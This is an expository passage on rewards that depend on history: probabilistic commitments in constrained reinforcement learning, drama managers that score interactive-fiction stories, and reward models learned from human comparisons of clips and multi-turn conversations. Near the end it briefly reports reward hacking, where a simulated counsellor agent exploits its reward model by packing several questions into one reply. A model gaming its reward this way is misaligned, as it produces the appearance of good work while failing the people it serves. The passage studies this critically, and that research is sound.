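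Making a constraint firmer can lead to worse outcomes. Durfee and Singh describe a robot that can open a gate for a human user. There is an even chance that a crowd will gather and make the trip to the switch unpleasant. Opening the gate gives the robot a reward of 1.01 without the crowd and −5.01 with it, while going to a safe place instead gives about −0.8 either way. A robot that has promised with certainty opens the gate even at −5.01. One that has promised with probability 0.5 can open it only when there is no crowd. If the user gains 3 whenever the gate opens, the average combined reward for robot and user is 1.0 with the certain promise, 1.6 with the weaker one and −0.8 with no promise. (Durfee and Singh give the robot's average under the certain promise as −3, but their own figures for the two cases average −2.) The weaker promise does better because it allows in advance for the case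 in which opening the gate would do more harm than good.

A penalty allows for such cases even if nobody foresaw them. If the agent passes a road accident on its way to the friend's flat, a finite penalty lets it stop and help, while a constraint of *p* = 1 doesn't, unless the designer has written in an exception. Durfee and Singh object to penalties because the other party may know what compensation to expect after a breach, but can't see the agent's other options and so can't tell how likely a breach is. A friend who has to decide today whether to book professional movers needs to know that probability, though it matters less if the compensation would cover the whole loss.

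### When no fixed penalty will do

A constraint can also require behaviour that no fixed penalty produces. Suppose helping always succeeds but lowers the agent's reward by 1, there are no other offers, and *p* is 0.8. The agent never helps if the penalty is below 1 and always helps if it is above 1. At exactly 1 it is indifferent, so the penalty still doesn't make it help four times in five. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy.

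The usual remedy is a penalty that increases while the agent falls short of the constraint and decreases when the agent does more than it has to. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add this penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the state, and prove that the resulting agent draws its actions from the optimal policy. For someone who has promised to help on most Saturdays, the multiplier records how far behind they are. After a few missed weeks it is high, and they help. This is also state augmentation, although the record is a single number rather than a list of promises.

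Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed penalties in deep learning. They object, among other things, that finding the right penalty takes too much computation. In an example where a neural network had to keep at most half of its parameters, a search over penalties needed seven full training runs, while a method with a changing multiplier needs only one. They add that a designer can relax a requirement by lowering its penalty and describe the change as tuning. If the requirement is an explicit number, such as *p* = 0.95, anyone can see when it changes and check whether the agent meets it. They accept penalties for mere preferences, and they warn that a model that satisfies a constraint in training may violate it on new data. Similarly, an agent that has learned to keep its promises to one group of people may break its promises to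 another.

### Conflicting promises and single failures

Suppose the agent has promised two friends help on the same Saturday, each with probability 0.9, and can only be in one place. No policy satisfies both constraints, so the linear program has no solution and can't help the agent choose which promise to break. Penalties would at least make it break the less important one. To avoid such conflicts, the agent can run the program with the new promise added to its existing commitments, and make the promise only if a solution exists. This lets the agent follow the rule "promise only what you can deliver", which no single Markov reward expresses in every environment. The check doesn't help if the agent is wrong about its environment when it promises.

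To deal with that kind of error, the 2017 version requires the agent to keep its commitment with probability at least *p* in every environment it considers possible. The 2020 version gives each possible environment a probability and requires *p* only on average. In one test, an agent commits to leaving a small maze that is equally likely to be empty, to contain food or to contain fire. If *p* is 0.5, its best policy is to stay in the maze with food and leave the other two. It leaves two times in three, so it keeps its commitment, even though it planned from the start to stay whenever it found food. The 2017 version would require it to leave at least half the time even when it found food.

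Even in a known environment, the constraint applies to the average over many possible Saturdays, and the friend experiences only one. The 2023 paper shows that an infinite penalty rules out any policy with even a small chance of a violation, but when vans can break down, that may rule out every policy. The friend can also learn very little from a single failure. An agent that keeps a commitment of 0.9 fails up to one time in ten, and the friend can't tell whether one failure came from bad luck or laziness. Twenty promises provide more evidence, because an honest agent would fail five or more times in only about 4% of such series. Zhang and colleagues leave open how easily others could verify an agent's good faith when they see its results but not its decisions.

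### Choosing the probability

Somebody also has to choose *p*, and the best value depends on both parties. In another experiment from the 2020 paper, one agent can walk down a corridor and close a door, which stops a wind that keeps a second agent from its goal. The first agent doesn't know beforehand whether the walk will benefit or cost it. If it looks only after itself, it closes the door one time in three. The table gives the expected returns for this case and for three commitments:

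| Probability of closing the door | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, no commitment | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| 0.6 | 9.06 | 6.84 | 15.90 |
| 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| 1 | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

The first agent loses almost nothing when the figure rises from 1/3 to 0.6, because it can close the door in the cases where it minds least. When the figure rises from 0.7 to 1, the first agent loses 3.72 and the second gains only 2.82.

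The 2021 paper proves that, for a given deadline, the promising agent's value falls with *p* in straight segments, each at least as steep as the one before, while the other party's value rises in straight segments that also get steeper. For example, a friend who hears "I'll help with probability 0.2" books movers anyway and gains nothing, but once the probability is high enough to rely on, every increase benefits them. The best total therefore always lies at a point where the promising agent's line bends or at one of the two ends, so the agents only need to compare a few values of *p*.

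This makes it practical to ask the other party which commitment would help most. The promising agent offers a short menu of deadlines and probabilities that it can meet, and states how much each option is worth to it. The other party adds its own value for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where a chef commits to having a chopped tomato on a plate for a waiter by a certain time. On a scale where no commitment scores 0 and a central planner who sees everything scores 100, menus of two options scored 99.6 and menus of five scored 99.8. A commitment chosen at random scored 14.5.

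The method assumes that both agents want to maximise the same total and report their values honestly. A self-interested agent could exaggerate how much it would lose from an early deadline, and the other agent would then settle for a weaker promise.

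## Drama managers: game software that scores whole stories

Keeping a promise means meeting a condition that is fairly easy to state, such as having the friend's boxes in the new flat by Saturday evening. Nobody has such a condition for narrative coherence, so a designer who wants a coherent story has to score the story as a whole. The earliest sustained attempt to do this comes from interactive fiction, a genre of computer games in which the player explores a place, collects objects and talks to characters.

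A drama manager is software that monitors a game and occasionally intervenes to keep the story coherent while leaving the player fairly free. Players who can go anywhere may find the solution to a mystery before they know the mystery exists. A fixed script prevents this but leaves them little to decide. Brenda Laurel proposed the idea of a drama manager in 1986, Joseph Bates recast it as an optimization problem in 1992, and Peter Weyhrauch developed and tested it in a 1997 dissertation.

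### Plot points and interventions

*Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) applies Weyhrauch's method to one day of a horror game. The player is a woman whose husband has inherited a mansion in a strange town. In one subplot, she finds a safe holding a puzzle box with a lens inside. When she puts the lens in a telescope, she sees an evil god approaching Earth on a comet. In the other subplot, a homeless man gradually confesses what he knows about a child the family had declared dead.

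The manager tracks plot points rather than every step the player takes. Plot points are events that matter to the story, such as finding the safe. Some have prerequisites. For example, to open the safe, the player must have found both the safe and its combination. A story is a sequence of plot points that satisfies these prerequisites.

After each plot point, the manager can do nothing or choose one of these interventions:

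- Cause: make a plot point happen. The homeless man starts talking about his past.
- Deny: make a plot point impossible. The bookcase that hides the safe becomes an ordinary bookcase, provided the player hasn't found the safe yet.
- Temporarily deny, and later re-enable: the safe disappears and turns up in a place the player hasn't visited.
- Hint: make a plot point more likely. The man mentions that the key to the crypt is in the basement.

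Permanent denials are risky. If removing the safe improves the story in 90% of games, the manager cannot repair the other 10%.

### The author's evaluation function

The author of the game doesn't write rules for when to intervene. Instead, the author writes an evaluation function, which takes a completed story, together with the manager's interventions, and returns a score. The score is a weighted sum of features:

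$$V(\text{story}) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(\text{story})$$

Nelson and Mateas (2008), in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management*, describe the features that Weyhrauch used:

- Thought flow is high when successive plot points concern the same topic.
- Activity flow is high when successive plot points happen in the same place.
- Momentum rewards certain pairs of plot points that build on each other especially well.
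- Motivation is high when earlier plot points give the player a reason for later ones.
- Options is high when the player has many meaningful goals to pursue early in the game and fewer towards the end.
- Manipulativity lowers the score for interventions that the player is likely to notice.

An invented example shows how such a function works. The player is a nephew staying at his aunt's house, and the game has five plot points:

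| Plot point | Place | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| He sees his aunt lock a drawer | Study | Drawer |
| He finds a small key | Garden | Drawer |
| He opens the drawer | Study | Drawer |
| The gardener tells him about a quarrel | Garden | Quarrel |
| He asks his aunt about the quarrel | Study | Quarrel |

He needs the key to open the drawer, and there are no other prerequisites. Story A follows the order of the table. In story B, he hears about the quarrel, finds the key, opens the drawer, asks his aunt about the quarrel and then sees her lock the drawer again.

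We can score thought flow as the share of the four neighbouring pairs that have the same topic, and activity flow as the share that have the same place. For motivation, we can check whether the three things he does himself come after the reasons for them. Seeing his aunt lock the drawer gives him a reason to look for a key and to open the drawer, and the gardener's story gives him a reason to question her. In story A all three actions come after their reasons, but in story B only one does. Suppose also that story A needed an intervention, in which the gardener walked up and started talking, and that the author deducts 0.2 for it.

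| Feature | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Thought flow | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Activity flow | 0 | 0.75 |
| Motivation | 1 | 0.33 |
| Lack of manipulation | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Total with 0.4 for activity flow and 0.2 for the rest | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Most readers would find story A more coherent, but a modest change in the weights would give story B the higher score because the nephew walks less in it. Activity flow has little to do with good storytelling, since a novel can change location on every page. Weyhrauch included it because a player is probably wandering around bored if every plot point happens somewhere new. Nelson and Mateas stress that the function is meant to rate the experience of playing, not the plot as a story to read.

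Of these features, motivation comes closest to the narrative coherence in Velleman's examples. But the author marks by hand which events motivate others, and the function only counts these connections. Marking them by hand works because all the plot points are known in advance.

The marks also keep the memory small. In the example, thought flow and activity flow depend only on the latest plot point and the next one, and motivation needs one flag for each plot point that has happened. Weyhrauch used similar regularities to search a whole game, *Tea for Three*, a simplified version of the detective game *Deadline*. He merged histories that were equivalent for the evaluation function, which reduced every possible course of the game to a table of about 2.7 million entries. The table had to match the features, so changing a feature meant reprogramming the table. Nelson and Mateas estimated in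 2005 that a table for their part of *Anchorhead* would need at least hundreds of millions of entries.

### When a few running totals are not enough

*Authoring an Interactive Narrative with Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management* (Nelson, Ashmore and Mateas, 2006) describes a game, *The Guilty*, whose design shows what can go wrong with a cruder record of the past. The player is a captain of the guard who investigates his partner's murder and eventually learns that he committed it himself. His motive depends on how the player has behaved, and the game settles his past piece by piece as the player discovers it.

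Their initial design kept running totals for the captain's traits, such as anger, lust and guilt, and used them to decide which clues and lines of dialogue to offer. This is a form of state augmentation, but it recorded the wrong things. A guilty choice raised the guilt total, which removed the innocent options from the next conversation, so the player was soon locked into one kind of character. The totals could also drift after the game had implied that the captain was having an affair, and the affair then stopped making sense because the game hadn't kept track of what it had already told the player.

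In the new design, the author marks each plot point with what it reveals. The evaluation function then rewards stories in which a consistent past emerges gradually and at least one important suspicion turns out to be false. The past can still be consistent because the game can later explain the misleading clue. The designers found that this approach seemed to solve many of their earlier problems, but they reported on the game's design, not on how people played it.

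### Learning when to intervene

Even with an evaluation function, the manager has to work out which interventions lead to high scores. Weyhrauch's practical method was a sampling search, which tries out possible interventions and player responses for one or a few steps, then generates random endings and averages their scores. Nelson and Mateas gave this search two seconds per decision in *Anchorhead*, where it did much worse than in *Tea for Three*.

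Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, trained the manager before the game began. In their version, the manager is the agent and the player is part of its environment. The state is everything that has happened so far, in order, including the manager's own interventions. The reward is the author's score for the finished story, which makes this a practical example of a history-based reward.

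Even ten plot points can occur in 3.6 million different orders if there are no prerequisites, so the manager can't store a separate value for every history. Nelson and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values instead. Its input is a matrix *M* with a row and a column for each plot point, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if *i* happened after *j*. If a game has four plot points, and 2, 4 and 1 have happened in that order, the matrix is

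$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Row 1 has a 1 in columns 2 and 4 because plot point 1 came after both. Plot point 3 hasn't happened, so its row and column contain only zeros. Ten plot points need only 100 entries. The matrix has a small gap, since it is still all zeros after the first plot point, whichever one that was.

The network learns from many thousands of simulated games. During each game, the algorithm moves the estimated value of every unfinished story towards the estimate for the story one step later. When the game ends, the evaluation function gives the true score, and over many games the estimates for earlier steps come to reflect these scores. During play, the manager picks the intervention that leads to the story with the highest estimated value.

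The simulated player in the tests chooses at random among the available plot points, with a higher chance for any that the manager has hinted at. For training, Nelson and colleagues also tried a player that uses the manager's own estimates. Leaving hints aside, it moves to state *s* with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\alpha V(s)}$$

where *V*(*s*) is the estimated value. With a positive α the player helps the manager, and with a negative α it tries to ruin the story. Training with a player that always helped gave the worst results of this kind, while one that sometimes helped and sometimes sabotaged usually gave the best. Nelson and colleagues suggest that sabotage teaches the manager to keep players out of situations where they could easily spoil the story.

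They compared the methods on *Tea for Three* and on one subplot of *Anchorhead*:

| Method | *Tea for Three*: mean | *Tea for Three*: median | *Anchorhead* subset: mean | *Anchorhead* subset: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling search | 96.3 | 96.7 | 42.5 | 50.5 |
| Learning with the random player | 81.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 70.5 |
| Learning with the mixed player | 91.3 | 93.3 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

The numbers are percentiles of the scores that stories get without a manager. At a mean of 96.3, the average score with the manager was higher than the scores of 96.3% of unmanaged stories. On the *Anchorhead* subset, the median story under sampling search was at percentile 50.5, so the search had practically no effect on the typical game. The percentiles don't show how large the improvement was, and they all depend on the author's function and a simulated player.

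The search did badly because the scores in the *Anchorhead* subset depend on a few early decisions. Without a manager, the stories fall into three groups with low, middling and high scores, and the comparison of policies suggests that the important choices have been made by about the sixth plot point. A search that looks only a few steps ahead can't determine where these choices lead. It also generates its random endings as if the manager would never intervene again, which makes it hard to plan a temporary denial together with the later re-enabling.

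More computing time can fix this. In 2008, Nelson and Mateas let a search run in the background for a minute between plot points. In a version of *Anchorhead* where the earlier search had failed, this one avoided the poorly rated stories and often produced highly rated ones. So the weak results in the table are evidence only against short searches.

On a larger part of *Anchorhead*, with both subplots, no method did particularly well. To test whether the manager lacked useful interventions, Nelson and colleagues let it cause, hint at, temporarily deny and re-enable every plot point, although a real game couldn't plausibly offer all of these. The learned policy then scored consistently high, but when the researchers read its stories, nearly all of them were identical.

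### One best story for everyone

*Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs* (Roberts, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) argues that a drama manager built to maximize a story score should be expected to produce little variety. If it can guide every player to the same excellent story, it has solved the problem as stated, and stories vary only when it fails to control a player. But people who replay a game want something different the second time.

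They therefore replace the reward with a target distribution, which says how often each complete story should occur. For every unfinished story *t*, the manager has a probability π(*a* | *t*) of choosing each intervention *a*. It tries to choose these probabilities so that every possible next step *t*′ occurs as often as the target requires:

$$P(t'\mid t) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid t)\,P(t'\mid a,t)$$

The algorithm builds a tree of stories, assigns the target probabilities to the finished ones, and sums them back towards the beginning. It then solves these equations for π at each branching point.

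Suppose the author wants half of all players to find the safe before they meet the homeless man. If the manager does nothing, 70% find the safe first. If it hints at the man, only 20% do. When the manager does nothing with probability *x*, the condition is

$$0.7x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.5$$

which gives *x* = 0.6, so the manager should give the hint in 40% of games. A target of 90% would be out of reach, because neither choice leads more than 70% of players to the safe first.

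When no exact solution exists, the original algorithm settles for a quick approximation. Bhat, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *A Globally Optimal Algorithm for TTD-MDPs*, find the policy that minimizes

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

where *p*(τ) is the target probability of a complete story τ and *q*(τ) is its actual probability. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They proved that the manager can optimize each branching point separately and still get the best overall result. It can even do so during play, if it can quickly work out how much target probability lies beyond each possible next step. The old and new methods gave almost identical results in their game tests, although the older one did clearly worse in some specially constructed cases.

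A function that scores each trajectory separately cannot express a target distribution over trajectories, just as it cannot express a preference that an agent keep its word at least half the time.

Roberts and colleagues tested the idea on a version of *Anchorhead* with 29 plot points and 90 interventions. They set a target probability of zero for stories that the evaluation function scored below 0.55, and made better stories somewhat more likely above that level. The full tree was too large, so they built one from a sample of stories and needed a fallback for games that left it. When the manager fell back on sampling search, it produced almost no stories below 0.55 and a good range above. When it stopped intervening, low-rated stories were more common than with no manager. The policy trained to maximize the score kept producing the same few top-rated stories.

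### Fifteen interventions in sixteen plot points

Nelson and Mateas had both worked on the target-distribution method, but in 2008 they argued that it doesn't give players more freedom. They counted interventions in a version of *Anchorhead* where the manager could cause, deny or re-enable every plot point. A game lasted 16 plot points, and the manager intervened about 15 times on average, both when it maximized the score and when it aimed for a target distribution. With a target distribution, the manager forced different stories on different players, but each player still had almost no influence on the story.

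In their view, a player has agency if acting differently leads to a meaningfully different story. The same actions don't have to produce different stories on different days. Random variation may even make the game harder to understand, because players can't tell which changes they caused.

Nelson and Mateas blamed the evaluation function for the coercion. It already included a feature called choices, which measures how many plot points could have come next at each stage, given the prerequisites and the manager's interventions. If the manager causes an event, only one plot point could have come next, and the score falls. When they raised this feature's weight from 15% to 50%, both systems intervened only about five times per game.

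This is good evidence that maximizing a score doesn't have to take control away from the player. It also shows that the result depends heavily on a weight that somebody has to choose. Nelson and Mateas report the drop in interventions but not the effect on thought flow or motivation, so it is unclear how much coherence was lost by giving the player more freedom. The interventions also included no hints, which a real game would probably use often and which players can ignore.

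The choices feature is a rough measure of freedom, too. If a player can pick up any of ten useless objects, and each counts as a plot point, it counts ten possibilities. Weyhrauch's options feature is closer to what players care about, because it counts meaningful goals. In *Tea for Three*, "talk to George about the new will" becomes a goal when the player finds a note that mentions the will. But the author had to identify twelve such goals by hand, while software can compute the choices feature.

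Roberts and colleagues have the better case on repetition. Bhat and colleagues point out that even with the choices feature, a player who repeats many of the same actions when replaying may get the same responses and find the game predictable. A function that rates each story separately can't reward variety between games. Target distributions also make sense when the aim is the spread itself. Nelson and Mateas accept them for museum tours, where guides should send visitors along different routes to avoid crowding.

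Specifying the target distribution isn't easy, though. In the *Anchorhead* tests, the researchers derived it from the evaluation function, so any mistake in the function carried over to the target. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution derived this way may not be the one the designer intended.

### What human players noticed

A simulated player that picks plot points at random differs from a person in important ways. Nelson and colleagues mention someone who finds a key and would be expected to unlock the door soon afterwards, but never sees the door because it is in a dark corner. The evaluation function is also limited because it measures how good the author thinks the story is and doesn't reflect the player's preferences, as Roberts and Isbell point out in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*.

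Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues, in *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, built a manager that takes both into account. It scores a possible future as

$$c\,p + (1-c)\,a$$

where *a* is the score from the author's rules and *p* is a prediction of how interesting the player will find the plot points. The prediction comes from the ratings of earlier players who behaved similarly, and *c* is the system's confidence in it. With little evidence about the player, the manager relies mostly on the author.

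Twenty-two people played a version of *Anchorhead* with and without this manager. About half had the manager in their first game and the rest in their second, because a game is easier the second time. The nine participants with little or no gaming experience benefited most. Several were lost without the manager, and one asked, "Can I quit the game?" Experienced players found some of the hints too obvious.

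Before the interviews, the researchers told participants which game had included the manager, so some of the praise may reflect what people thought they were supposed to notice. Much of the praise was for help getting unstuck, which an ordinary hint system might have provided just as well, whether or not it made the story more coherent.

In *Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game*, Sullivan, Chen and Mateas were the first to connect a score-maximizing drama manager to a fully playable game. In the game, *EMPath*, the player needs a candle and a magic talisman to escape a 25-room dungeon. Moving from an abstract model to a real game revealed that the evaluation function did not account for time. A player could wander through empty rooms between two plot points without lowering the score. Sullivan and colleagues added a feature called story density, which lowers the score when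 the player passes through too many or too few rooms between plot points.

Their early tests with players suggested that the manager improved the experience. Chen later reported in *Inventing the Future of AI for Games* that more than 100 people had tried *EMPath*, but warned that games small enough for a research project often fail to show significant differences. Players have to notice a difference in their overall experience, and two short quests in 25 rooms give a story few chances to go badly without a manager.

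## Learning from human comparisons of behaviour over time

The drama managers relied on a score an author wrote by hand, and modest changes to its weights could change which story scored best. A designer can instead show people examples of behaviour, ask which they prefer and fit a reward function to their answers, so nobody has to define what makes a promise binding or a story coherent. But the fitted function can capture a preference only if its form can represent it and the examples show it, and the usual version of the method has trouble with each condition when a preference spans time.

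### How the standard method works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model gives every step a score r̂. The summed scores S₁ and S₂ of the two clips then predict the person's choice:

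$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

Two clips with equal sums each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring clip to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. The agent learns to maximize the scores at the same time, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. Developers later used versions of this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

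### Fitting scores to a promise

Suppose judges compare trajectories from the moving-house example, where both trajectories in a pair begin the same way. They choose helping if a promise was made and resting if not. As with hand-written rewards, no pair of scores *h* for helping and *r* for resting can fit both groups of answers. If the groups are equally large, the best fit is *h* = *r*, and the model predicts the judges' choices no better than chance.

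Unequal groups are more dangerous because the failure is harder to notice. If three quarters of the pairs begin with a promise, judges choose helping in three quarters of all pairs, and the best fit is *h* − *r* = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The model now gets 75% of the answers right, but an agent trained on these scores will help every Saturday, whether or not it promised. If three quarters of the pairs begin without a promise, it will rest every Saturday. The scores depend on how often promises came up in the questions, so collecting more answers in the same proportions won't fix the problem.

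A reward model that takes the whole clip as input can tell the two cases apart, but only if the clip includes the promise. Suppose the clips start on Saturday morning, after the promise was made. A judge who hasn't heard about the promise can't take it into account, while one who has will choose helping in some pairs and resting in others, even though those pairs give the reward model identical input. Giving the model memory doesn't help, because the promise isn't in its input.

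A short clip is unlikely to show both a promise and its delivery. In a run of 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip can start in 951 places. If the agent delivers 40 steps after promising, only 10 of those clips, about 1%, contain both events. If it delivers 50 or more steps after promising, none do. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest using a recurrent network for rewards that depend on the whole sequence of observations. With two-second clips, such a network could only learn connections between events that fit within two seconds.

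Christiano and colleagues kept the clips short to reduce the human effort each comparison took. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers, who had asked people to compare whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human effort.

### Reward models that remember

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave the reward model a memory *h* that it updates at each step:

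$$G(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The judge gives one number *G* to a whole trajectory. The system has to learn the reward *R*, the starting memory and the update rule δ from many such numbers, without scores for individual steps.

One of their test tasks closely resembles a promise. An agent moves around a room for 100 steps, and a treasure zone gives rewards only if the agent has already picked up a key in another zone. The state contains the agent's position but not whether it has the key. A reward model without memory predicted the trajectories' scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, while the model that did best across the tasks had an error of 0.39. When the researchers plotted this second model's memory, the values before and after the agent picked up the key formed separate groups. The network had in effect learned to record whether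 the agent had the key, which a designer would otherwise add to the state by hand. The system also passes this memory to the agent, which needs it to act correctly.

The labels, however, came from a programmed rule, not people. The researchers also limited the network's memory to two numbers, which they knew in advance would be enough for every task. With promises between real people, a designer wouldn't know how much memory to allow.

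Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, worked with real human choices. Their reward model uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It replaces the plain sum over a clip with

$$S = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step *t*, and the weight *w*ₜ depends on the whole clip. The weights reflect Kahneman's finding that people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments. The researchers acted as the judges themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. Agents trained on the learned rewards got these average scores:

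| Tasks | Reward without memory | Reward from a recurrent network | Preference Transformer | The task's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

In the maze, the weights rose sharply when the agent turned towards the goal or flipped over. In a separate test with 300 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do double backflips. It couldn't learn this from a reward without memory, because such a reward can't count rotations.

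The backflip is better evidence than the table that memory helps. The recurrent network also has a memory, but it barely improved on the memoryless reward in the maze and did worse with the robot arm. The transformer also did well when a program that added up per-step rewards replaced the human judges, so some of its advantage comes from giving the agent more useful guidance along the way. A better reward would not have been enough for keeping promises in the main tests, because the agent's policy depended only on the current state and it would have acted the same way on both Saturdays.

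### Judging a clip by what will follow

A clip can also end too early. In the parking-permit example, the agent has promised to have a permit ready in 100 steps and must apply today to keep that promise. Applying carries a penalty of 0.1, and breaking the promise carries a penalty of 5. In a clip that shows only today, not applying has the higher sum of rewards. Most judges would still prefer that the agent apply, because they are thinking about what comes next.

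Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Where outcomes are certain, a clip σ that runs from state *s*₀ to state *s*_T has a regret of

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where *V*\* is the highest return that an agent can get from a state onwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, use the bootstrapped return instead, which is the sum so far plus whatever the judge expects to follow. Without discounting, the two choices compare as follows:

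| Today | Sum so far | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for the permit | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Doesn't apply | 0 | −5 | 4.9 |

Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on 1,812 judgements from 50 people, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with about 54% for the summed-reward model. The gain is small, but reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few judgements to train on.

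Comparing behaviour by regret requires the judge to know what good behaviour looks like. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that an assistant can set reminders, and therefore prefers a reply that promises one. Software that assumes the judge is right about the world will learn to reward such promises for their own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's method learns separate functions for what the judge wants and what the judge expects. They prove that, under their axioms, it recovers the right reward even if the expectations are wrong. In their simulation, it learned the same reward from two judges who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls of a 25-square grid. This took roughly 15,000 comparisons, and the judges' choices were simulated.

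Both approaches still assume a Markov reward. They account for what happens after the clip but not before it, so the state must already record the promise.

### Conversations of many turns

A chatbot's reward model usually takes the conversation so far as input, including any promise made earlier. But Knox points out in *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* that raters compare single replies, and that training then maximizes each reply's score on its own, as if the discount factor were 0. This would be reasonable if raters judged each reply by regret, because the score would then already reflect the reply's consequences. It is less reasonable if they simply like how a reply sounds. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained on next-turn rewards are known to improve the immediate turn but make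 the conversation as a whole worse.

*InterMT* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of comparison for conversations that mix text and images. In a prefix comparison, people choose the better next reply to a shared beginning. In a chain comparison, they choose the better whole conversation. Prefix comparisons can teach a model to keep a promise, since the shared beginning contains the promise. Chain comparisons are better suited to judging whether the assistant should have promised at all, which is harder to tell from a single reply.

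Comparing whole conversations takes people a lot of time, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, generated the comparisons automatically. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro continued the opening of a real conversation in two ways, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. The assistant answers normally in the better version, while in the worse one it gives a good answer to a slightly different question at every turn. The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones, trained a reward model on both, and used that model to choose among candidate replies in three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as the judge, judged the resulting conversations better than those produced with a reward model trained on the ordinary pairs alone.

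The same model wrote the added training conversations and judged the results, so its favourable judgments are weak evidence that people would agree. The pairs are also poorly suited to teaching promise-keeping. Each bad reply fails to answer the message before it, so a reward model can identify the worse conversation by checking one turn at a time. To learn about promises, it would need pairs in which every reply is fine on its own and the conversations differ only in how two replies relate to each other.

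An agent trained over whole conversations can still exploit the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* tested this with simulated counselling sessions. The counsellor learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions in one reply.

### Rewarding a consistent persona

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to stay in character. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for patients or students, but a simulated patient with depression may be "cured" after a few kind words. A second language model acts as the judge *J*, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Two of the three measures, for a persona description *P* and replies *r*₁ to *r*_T, are

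$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

The first measure checks each reply against the character's description. The second checks it against every earlier reply, and a single contradiction reduces that reply's score to 0. A third measure checks answers to questions about the character against the description. The judge agreed with human raters in about four out of five cases, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another.

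The researchers rewarded the model after each turn, with the whole dialogue as the state. The first measure rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it stayed high in longer conversations. These gains are large, but the first measure compares each reply with a fixed description, so it doesn't depend on earlier turns. The reward didn't include the second measure, which concerns how replies relate to each other.

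Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards may penalize justified changes. A patient who slowly improves over many sessions departs from the description, just like one who is cured in a single turn. In a novel, the earlier chapters may have prepared for the gradual change. Promises raise the same difficulty. If an agent says "I'll help on Saturday", and later says "I won't come, then" because the friend has released it from the promise, the second line contradicts the first. The friend's release doesn't count because *C*_line compares only the agent's own lines.

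### Too many explanations fit

All these methods restrict the form of the reward, and they have to. Tan and colleagues show why with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that the shopper likes apples more than oranges. But if utility may depend on the whole sequence in any way, a function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other fits equally well.

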